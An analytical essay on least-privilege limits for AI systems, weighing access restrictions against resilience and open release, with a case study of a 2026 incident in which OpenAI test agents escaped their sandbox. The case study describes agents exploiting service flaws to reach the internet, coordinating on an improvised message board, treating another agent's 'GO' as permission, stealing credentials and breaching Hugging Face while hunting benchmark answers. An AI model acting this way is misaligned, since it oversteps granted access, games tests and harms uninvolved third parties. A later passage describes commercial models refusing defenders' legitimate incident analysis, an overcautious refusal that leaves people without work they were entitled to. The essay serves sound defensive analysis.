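The principle of least privilege, a long-established rule in computer security, is to give each person or program only the access its task requires. A hotel cleaner's key might open the rooms on one floor but not the office safe. The manager can follow this rule without suspecting the cleaner of anything, and it also limits the damage if she loses the key.

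Drexler made similar proposals for AI services. He points out that a system can't do a task that depends on information it doesn't have, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. This also applies to services that work together, because a component can't pass on information it never received, however it communicates. A developer can also store a system's memory separately, so that the system doesn't carry what it learned in one job into the next.

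He says developers can build such limits into a system by restricting the information they give it, compressing it into a smaller model that holds less, or returning it to a saved state after each job. They can also train specialists for single tasks and combine them. An operator watching a system that organises food production would expect it to use services for cooking and delivery, but a request to a service that makes nerve poisons should trigger a warning.

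Drexler doesn't claim that any of these measures would be enough. He also expected systems to reliably lack skills far from their tasks, so that a translation system couldn't steer a vehicle. That is no longer a safe assumption, because a general model has the same hacking ability whether its job is to test a company's defences or fill in a spreadsheet. Its operator therefore has to rely more on limiting what the model can access.

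### An email assistant with only the access it needs

Stix and colleagues turned least privilege into a framework for reducing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. They would ideally base restrictions on the system's abilities and tendencies, but researchers don't agree on which abilities are dangerous or at what level. The framework therefore bases restrictions on three things that the people deploying the system can decide.

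A system's deployment context is what it is used for and where. An army might use one system to transliterate old documents and another to choose targets, and a failure of the second would be far worse. Affordances are the system's means of acting, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what the system may do with those means. A system connected to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not publish them.

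Stix and colleagues would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards. For others, they ask whether the task requires each affordance and permission, what else each one makes possible, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

One worked example is an assistant that summarises and replies to a person's email. The inbox contains nothing very sensitive. The first design gives the assistant access to the user's email, calendar and files, and to the internet. It may read, send and delete messages, and download attachments.

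The assistant doesn't need the internet to answer email, so it loses that. It also loses permission to delete messages, because archiving them clears the inbox just as well and the user can get them back. The remaining access becomes narrower:

| Original access | Possible accident | Narrower access |
|---|---|---|
| All the user's files | Attaching a confidential document | One folder that only the user can add files to |
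| The whole inbox | Telling one person what another wrote | Only the conversation it is answering |
| Full calendar | Mentioning a private appointment | Only which times are free or busy |
| All attachments | Downloading malicious software | No downloads, or only small files of safer types |

The user could also approve each message before the assistant sends it. These limits make the assistant less useful, since it can't look up what somebody wrote last month. It could ask for more access when needed, but the user might agree without considering the consequences.

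The example leaves out attackers who hide instructions to the assistant in an email. The narrower access would help here too, because a hijacked assistant that sees only one conversation can't reveal the others. It could still reveal that conversation by email, even without an internet browser.

Stix and colleagues expect this approach to become harder to maintain because, as systems improve, companies will have more to gain from giving them wider access. Future systems might also persuade people to grant them access, or get round the limits themselves. They treated this as a longer-term problem, but OpenAI's agents first got round a ban on internet access in May 2026, about six months after the report.

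### What OpenAI's agents had, and what they reached

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July incident, which began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack flawed software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access or any approved way to contact agents working on other tasks. The agents could reach Artifactory, a service that used limited internet access to fetch software packages for them.

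Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face server processes and got full control of at least one machine, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's live systems, saw limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

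The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test, though no one had told them to attack it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise their scores.

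METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a partly independent account. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

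Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore provides little check on OpenAI's account of the early warnings in May and June, or of what the agents did in OpenAI's network after 13 July.

### Would either control have prevented it?

Screening customers would not have prevented the incident, because no customer was involved. OpenAI never intended to release the main model, and its own staff ran the tests. OpenAI later quarantined the model's parameters, but it expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

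Tighter permissions might have helped early on. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for Artifactory, and in May the agents used it to leave notes for one another, which didn't require a security flaw. The agents needed to fetch packages, but they had no obvious need to leave files for agents doing other tasks.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had another message board. They also used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Even a sufficiently narrow rule can fail if the agent can break the software that enforces it.

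The incident also shows a weakness in Drexler's point that components can't pass on what they don't have. If one component has internet access, every component connected to it may be able to gain it too. The message board removed the separation between jobs, because an agent could leave its discoveries for others to use after its run ended.

Limiting how many services an agent can reach can reduce risk, even if each service looks safe. Suppose that each service has a 2% chance of containing a route to the internet that the agent can exploit. If these chances are independent, an agent that can reach 30 services has a 45% chance of finding at least one route (1 − 0.98³⁰). With three services, the chance is 6%.

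An operator can also limit how long an agent runs and how much computing it uses. Shah's definition of a service included limits on time and resources, but the agents behind most of the incident used an exceptionally large amount of computing and rarely gave up on a task. A lower limit might have ended many runs before they did damage. However, OpenAI ran the test to measure what the models could do, and a lower limit would have made that measurement less accurate.

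OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. Drexler's warning system works best when dangerous requests stand out, and an attack stands out much less during a hacking test.

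### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now bars high-risk jobs from accessing the internet, either directly or through other services. These jobs may get online material only from a controlled service, which supplies stored copies for particular tasks. Untrusted code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these machines can still reach.

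Two layers of protection can be much safer than one. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Both will fail more often than that if an agent can use the same service to bypass them, which explains why OpenAI is restricting such services as well.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to cover all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

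OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the monitoring may do worse on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI had also tested the old sandbox and thought it was secure.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the same instructions and software as the versions its customers use. Even this large improvement may not be enough for a large group of agents. If 500 agents would otherwise have attacked something, a hundredfold reduction leaves five, and one successful attack could be enough if the agents can share it.

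Unlike customer checks, limits on an AI system can still work after a developer publishes the model's parameters, because whoever runs the model decides what it can reach. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can keep it away from patient records, but a criminal who downloads the same model has no reason to limit it. Least privilege is therefore better suited to preventing accidents than misuse, though someone running a model at home is unlikely to contain a capable agent better than OpenAI did.

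### Accidents between services

Drexler worries that coupled services might cause accidents by starting to behave together like an agent, and he sees no clear line between agents and other systems. He asks for research on how to design reliable combinations of services and on what dangerous agents might look like, so that designers can recognise one forming. He thinks preventing such behaviour among stable services with limited tasks would be easier than containing a superintelligent agent that can rewrite itself.

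OpenAI's agents behaved in much this way. They started on separate tasks, but some began looking for flaws while others collected credentials or coordinated the work. Some dropped their own tasks to gather access that might help the group. OpenAI believes the agents cooperated because it had deliberately trained models to work together.

One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because the action seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. If OpenAI had tested the first agent alone, it might have concluded that the agent would stop. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to prevent the transfer of private data, but this didn't stop the group.

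Drexler hoped that different AI systems could check one another, and he considered diversity essential for this. The incident involved little diversity, because copies of one model did most of the work. It is therefore weak evidence against checks by independently developed systems, but a good reason not to count copies of the same model as separate checks.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo raises a more basic difficulty, arguing that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. When writing his essay, for example, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that understanding. Like Shah, he expects systems that learn their own internal organisation to outperform services that people have divided up in ways they can understand.

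Even if each service is limited, a coordinating service has to combine them for new tasks. Ngo thinks this coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans. If it pursued a goal of its own, it could use the other services to achieve it. He doesn't discuss permissions, but a coordinator that can direct every service effectively has nearly all their permissions.

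This makes it hard, though not impossible, to apply least privilege to the coordinator. A coordinator planning a factory's repairs could be allowed to request payments but not make them, with a separate service or a person approving each one. Every approval takes time, and an approver who doesn't understand the whole plan may miss the danger. Ngo also expects companies to remove people from such decisions once those people no longer improve on the AI's advice. He guessed that Drexler would propose dividing the coordinator into limited services too, which again raises the question of whether a divided system can compete.

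### Who sets the limits when services have different owners?

In practice, each owner can set limits only on its own service. Suppose a small firm's agent books travel through an airline and pays through a bank. The firm wants one ticket, but the agent buys 40. The airline sees 40 valid bookings and the bank sees 40 valid payments, so neither knows that anything has gone wrong.

The firm can best choose the limit because it knows the task. It could give the agent a single-use payment code that is capped at £400 and expires that evening. The bank has to offer and enforce such codes. If the agent can also pay through another company with no such limit, the bank's code protects only the account at that bank.

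The Hugging Face case was harder because Hugging Face had never agreed to work with OpenAI's agents. The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, all of which allowed changes to content on the site. OpenAI controlled the agents' network, Hugging Face controlled what each credential allowed, and the users controlled where they kept their credentials. The agents also took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a base for later attacks. None of these companies or users could set permissions for the whole chain of systems, and some didn't know they were part of it.

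A cloud company could set common limits, but only for the services on its own machines. Service owners could also agree on credentials that name a task, a spending limit and an expiry date, but in a decentralised ecosystem nobody can make every owner accept them. So each owner has to assume that somebody else's limits have failed and protect its service accordingly, as Hugging Face had to when OpenAI's sandbox failed.

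## What does restriction cost, and what do its critics propose instead?

Restricting a basic AI service can leave defenders without a tool that attackers still have, and it gives power to whoever keeps access. A permanent restriction could also require governments to watch what people do on their own computers. Many critics therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing hospitals, software companies and governments to cope with harmful uses of AI instead of trying to stop AI from spreading.

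### Defenders without tools

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff wanted an AI model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant showing it real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked these requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

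Clement Delangue, one of Hugging Face's founders, concluded that all defenders, not just a selected few, need powerful models without restrictions. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* also quotes Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant, who said restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models.

In its official account, the company was more moderate. It said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen passwords in the attack records from leaving the company.

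Developers' main answer is to verify defenders and give them fuller access, which mostly helps those who apply before they need it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, but by then the attack was over. Anthropic later opened its own programme to more applicants, but even its two-day target for processing applications to the lowest tier would have been slow for an attack that ran from a Saturday to a Monday.

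The earlier formula for risk removed leaves out this cost. To include it, let f be the share of defenders whom the restriction blocks, d the share of expected harm that defenders would prevent if they all had the service, and t the chance that a blocked defender finds a substitute:

Net risk removed = u × b × (1 − s) − f × d × (1 − t)

With the earlier figures for a market full of substitutes (u at 0.6, b and s at 0.9), blocking attackers removes about 5.4% of the expected harm. Suppose d is 0.6 and half the blocked defenders find a substitute. If the restriction blocks one defender in ten, it adds back 3%, leaving a net reduction of 2.4%. If it blocks one in five, it adds back 6%, and expected harm rises slightly overall.

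In practice, t may well be lower than s. A criminal doesn't care where a model comes from, but a bank's security team may need its lawyers' approval to use a Chinese one. Once substitutes are common, a provider may therefore reduce risk more by approving defenders quickly than by catching a few more attackers.

Some honest users need a copy of a model for reasons unrelated to security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A hosted service needs a connection, so it couldn't help them even if its owner approved their access.

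### Power for those who keep access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thinks restricting models could be more dangerous than letting people have them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. He argues that these models are general tools, like computers or pens, so nobody can guarantee that they will never do harm. A developer that has to guarantee safety must therefore keep the model to itself and offer the public only a narrow service.

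People inside the company still have the full model. They can retrain it, study how it works, use it without filters and build a better one with it, so their lead may grow. Would-be competitors need a licence first. Howard warns that the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, and that established companies could come to control it.

He then argues that licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI's progress levels off. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, anyone who cares about power would need the full model. Some would steal it or bribe employees, while others would work their way into the companies and agencies that control it. The rest of society would have only the narrow service to protect itself with. On this argument, restriction does the most damage in the future its supporters want to prepare for.

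Howard also says that restrictions will fail because models are easy to copy. The two claims are in some tension, since a model that everyone has copied gives nobody an advantage. He could answer that criminals and spies would have stolen copies while law-abiding people went without, but this would hold only until a company published an equivalent, as Z.ai did about five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The longer such a restriction lasts, the longer it protects people and the longer those with access keep their lead, so a short one limits both.

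Even a lead of a few months may matter if a company keeps renewing it and uses each new model to build the next. Governments can also use restrictions for their own ends. The American order that cut off access to Fable 5 in June applied to foreign nationals regardless of what they used it for, and people abroad had no vote with which to oppose it.

Publishing models wouldn't remove this power entirely, because a few companies would still own most of the data centres needed to run large models for millions of people. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a commentary on a recent version of Howard's argument, suggests other ways to limit it, including independent audits, liability for harm, and rules for high-risk uses. Howard himself favours regulating how people use AI instead of how they develop it, mainly through liability. Liability gives a hospital or a bank good reason to be careful, but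 it won't deter a terrorist who expects to die or a blackmailer nobody can trace.

### Surveillance

Keeping a service restricted permanently would require not only checking customers but also stopping other developers from building an equivalent and everyone else from running a copy. As models get cheaper to run, inspectors would have to check ever smaller computers. Suppose a dangerous model needs a $300,000 server today and the cost falls by a factor of three each year. Inspectors could start with data centres, but after five years they would have to check computers in people's homes that cost about $1,200.

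Howard quotes Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who has studied how chips could help governments monitor AI training. Shavit considered it ethically unacceptable to police people's use of their personal computers. Howard thinks central control would require such policing, because people can train large models by connecting personal computers over the internet.

Drexler's world of services raises the same worry, although it looks much like ordinary life. To keep it stable, someone might have to stop most people from building powerful AI or using it without filters. The people already in charge would probably do this, and they could use the same powers to stay in charge. Any plan to prevent everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI has much the same implication.

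The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, has argued that extreme surveillance might be justified. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines a world in which physics allows anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with cheap, common materials. Some people would do it, and no city would be safe for long. Bostrom thinks a civilisation that discovered such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing and governments able to act together globally. He doesn't claim that such a technology exists, and he acknowledges that the surveillance could support tyranny.

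The policing would also have to be almost perfect. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon in a given year, there would be 800 such people in a world of eight billion, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight.

Temporary restrictions don't require this kind of surveillance. Anthropic monitors its own customers, and a DNA supplier checks orders that customers choose to send it. The surveillance objection applies mainly to proposals to keep a basic service restricted after others have learned to build it. Supporters of those proposals would need an argument like Bostrom's.

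### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the fullest alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. With limited exceptions, they oppose policies that restrict who can get powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They call these policies nonproliferation.

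Critics of restriction doubt that anyone could enforce it, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and governments can easily afford the training. They also think the attempt would make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can attack all of them, much as worms spread between Windows computers in the 2000s. A country that relies on keeping a model secret will also be badly prepared if somebody leaks it.

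Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, because a model given only part of a task often can't detect harm. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal a password. Companies can defend themselves with email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training.

These defences work the same way whether the attacker used Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all. Switching to a substitute doesn't help an attacker get past an email filter, so s, which weakens access control more than any other quantity, doesn't affect how well these defences work.

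Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean acting before harm occurs so that fewer shocks cause damage and the damage is less severe. A shock might be an attack or the sudden release of a dangerous model. They recommend policies such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They think these policies would help however AI develops.

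They also recommend promoting open models, but admit that doing so could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. They concede that nonproliferation would look appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI were superintelligent, though they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

### How resilience works for software flaws

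A software company can use AI to attack its own products before anyone else does. One established method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until one makes it fail. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to fuzz open-source software. After finding a flaw, a company has to fix it and get customers to install the fix. Some flaws will remain, so customers also need ways to detect intrusions and recover from them.

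Hugging Face's response shows the later steps. Its AI monitoring spotted the intrusion, and staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets. The response didn't stop the agents from getting in, but it limited what they achieved. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

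Narayanan and Kapoor say that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders, so restricting it would be counterproductive unless that balance changes. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Project Glasswing found many flaws, which supports their view, but GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes to build attacks before users had received the fixes. AI may therefore help defenders more with finding flaws than with installing fixes, which is slower and may never happen on some devices, such as old hospital scanners.

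### How resilience works for biological threats

To reduce the risk of biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the materials and equipment an attacker needs. They argue that information about biological weapons is already online, so AI doesn't create a wholly new danger. They favour screening orders for dangerous materials, and point out that AI can help screening software recognise dangerous sequences. They also want governments to spend more on preventing pandemics, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

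Howard makes a similar case about benchtop DNA synthesizers. If someone could use one to make a dangerous pathogen, securing all of them would be a big job, but a much smaller and less intrusive one than restricting the world's computers.

These proposals still restrict access, but to DNA and laboratory equipment instead of AI, so the disagreement is partly about which component to control. Nobody can download physical materials, but someone who already works in a well-equipped laboratory may be able to avoid the checks.

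### Harms that outrun the defence

Resilience works best when people can contain the damage and recover from it. A company can restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack, but an engineered pathogen may spread faster than anyone can respond.

Suppose that one person catches such a virus, the number of infections doubles every four days, and a vaccine takes 100 days. After those 25 doublings, about 34 million people have been infected. If scientists can produce the vaccine in 60 days, the figure is about 33,000. The faster vaccine would spare tens of millions of people from infection, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But about 33,000 people would still catch the virus before the first dose, and society's ability to recover would not help those who died.

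The example exaggerates a little, since people would stay at home and health workers would isolate the sick. It also leaves out the months it can take to manufacture enough vaccine for everyone.

Slow adoption of AI may not protect against attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor show that hospitals and other careful institutions take years to adopt new methods because mistakes can do serious harm and regulators oversee them. A terrorist doesn't need a regulator's approval, and one successful attacker can do a lot of damage while everyone else is still testing the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though, that researchers know very little about how criminals use AI.

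### Using both

Restriction and resilience can work together, because restriction lengthens the adaptation buffer and resilience makes use of it.

PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has proposed giving the government early access to the most powerful models, together with engineers to find and repair security flaws, without delaying public releases. Defenders' head start would then last only as long as the developer's ordinary preparations for release. That may be enough time for a web company that can update its own servers overnight, but not for a power station.

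In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes letting leading developers cooperate on security without fear of antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The Institute admits that few models would qualify, because a model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish, and pose no threat to its developer's intellectual property.

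Under either plan, developers must still choose whether to restrict a model or publish it, since they can't restrict it after publication. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that nonproliferation draws attention away from better defences. For example, hospitals could put off installing security patches if they assumed that Anthropic's checks would protect them.

### Where companies and governments stood in autumn 2026

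Meta made the most prominent case for open models. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that runs on a personal computer, and promised to publish a version of its much more capable Muse Spark 1.2. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg warned against leaving superintelligence to a few companies or governments. CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate* (2026) quotes his view that no single system could serve everyone's conflicting values.

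The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* quotes Zuckerberg describing "balance of power as the foundation of safety". A balance of power can restrain governments and companies that fear retaliation, but it protects much less against someone who wants to start an epidemic and doesn't expect to survive it.

Zuckerberg also defended distillation, saying people should be free to learn from anything they can observe (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). If American law followed that principle, substitutes for restricted models would probably appear sooner.

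Meta proposed to consider risk when deciding what to publish. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. The company has a commercial interest in openness, because other businesses may come to depend on its models.

Anthropic was more cautious, but did not ask for a general ban. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. In November, Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, accused him of exaggerating the dangers to get open models outlawed and stay in control. Anthropic profits from selling access to closed models, but that doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 is dangerous,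 and anyone can download the model and check Anthropic's tests.

Other American companies were moving towards open models. By early December, Amazon had released its first open model and Nvidia planned to expand its range, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

The US government worried more about dependence on Chinese models than about open models themselves. Mozilla says that the government debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that in August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary reviews of advanced AI. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because developers can't withdraw an open model if a danger is discovered later.

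By November, officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted the models themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The government was stricter about computing power, issuing rules on 16 November to limit remote access to advanced American chips, as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports. The rules are meant to make it harder for Chinese developers to train their best models on rented American chips.

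A ban would have been expensive by then. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) describes a congressional report which found that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines. The report recommended that the United States build up its own open models, and Uren agreed.

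### What each side would have to show

Supporters of temporary restrictions would have to show that defenders use the extra time well. For Mythos Preview, they could estimate how many more patches users had installed by the end of August than they would have if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. They would also need to count the defenders whom the restriction shut out.

A permanent restriction requires a stronger case. Its supporters would have to show that a few people could cause a catastrophe with the service, that no defence would work in time, and that the powers needed for enforcement would be less dangerous than the service.

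Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that defences hold once attackers have capable models of their own. The release of GLM-5.3 offers a test. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, successful attacks on organisations that install security updates promptly and watch for intruders shouldn't rise much over the next year or two. A rise in attacks on organisations that do neither would be weaker evidence against them, since those organisations never tried resilience. In biology, where attacks are too rare to show a trend, governments could test DNA suppliers with disguised orders and time how long laboratories take to identify an unfamiliar virus.

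Howard would need evidence that full access gives companies an advantage that lasts after equivalents appear and that audits, courts and competition law can't contain. Zuckerberg would have to show that giving powerful AI to everyone helps people stop an attacker who isn't afraid of being caught.
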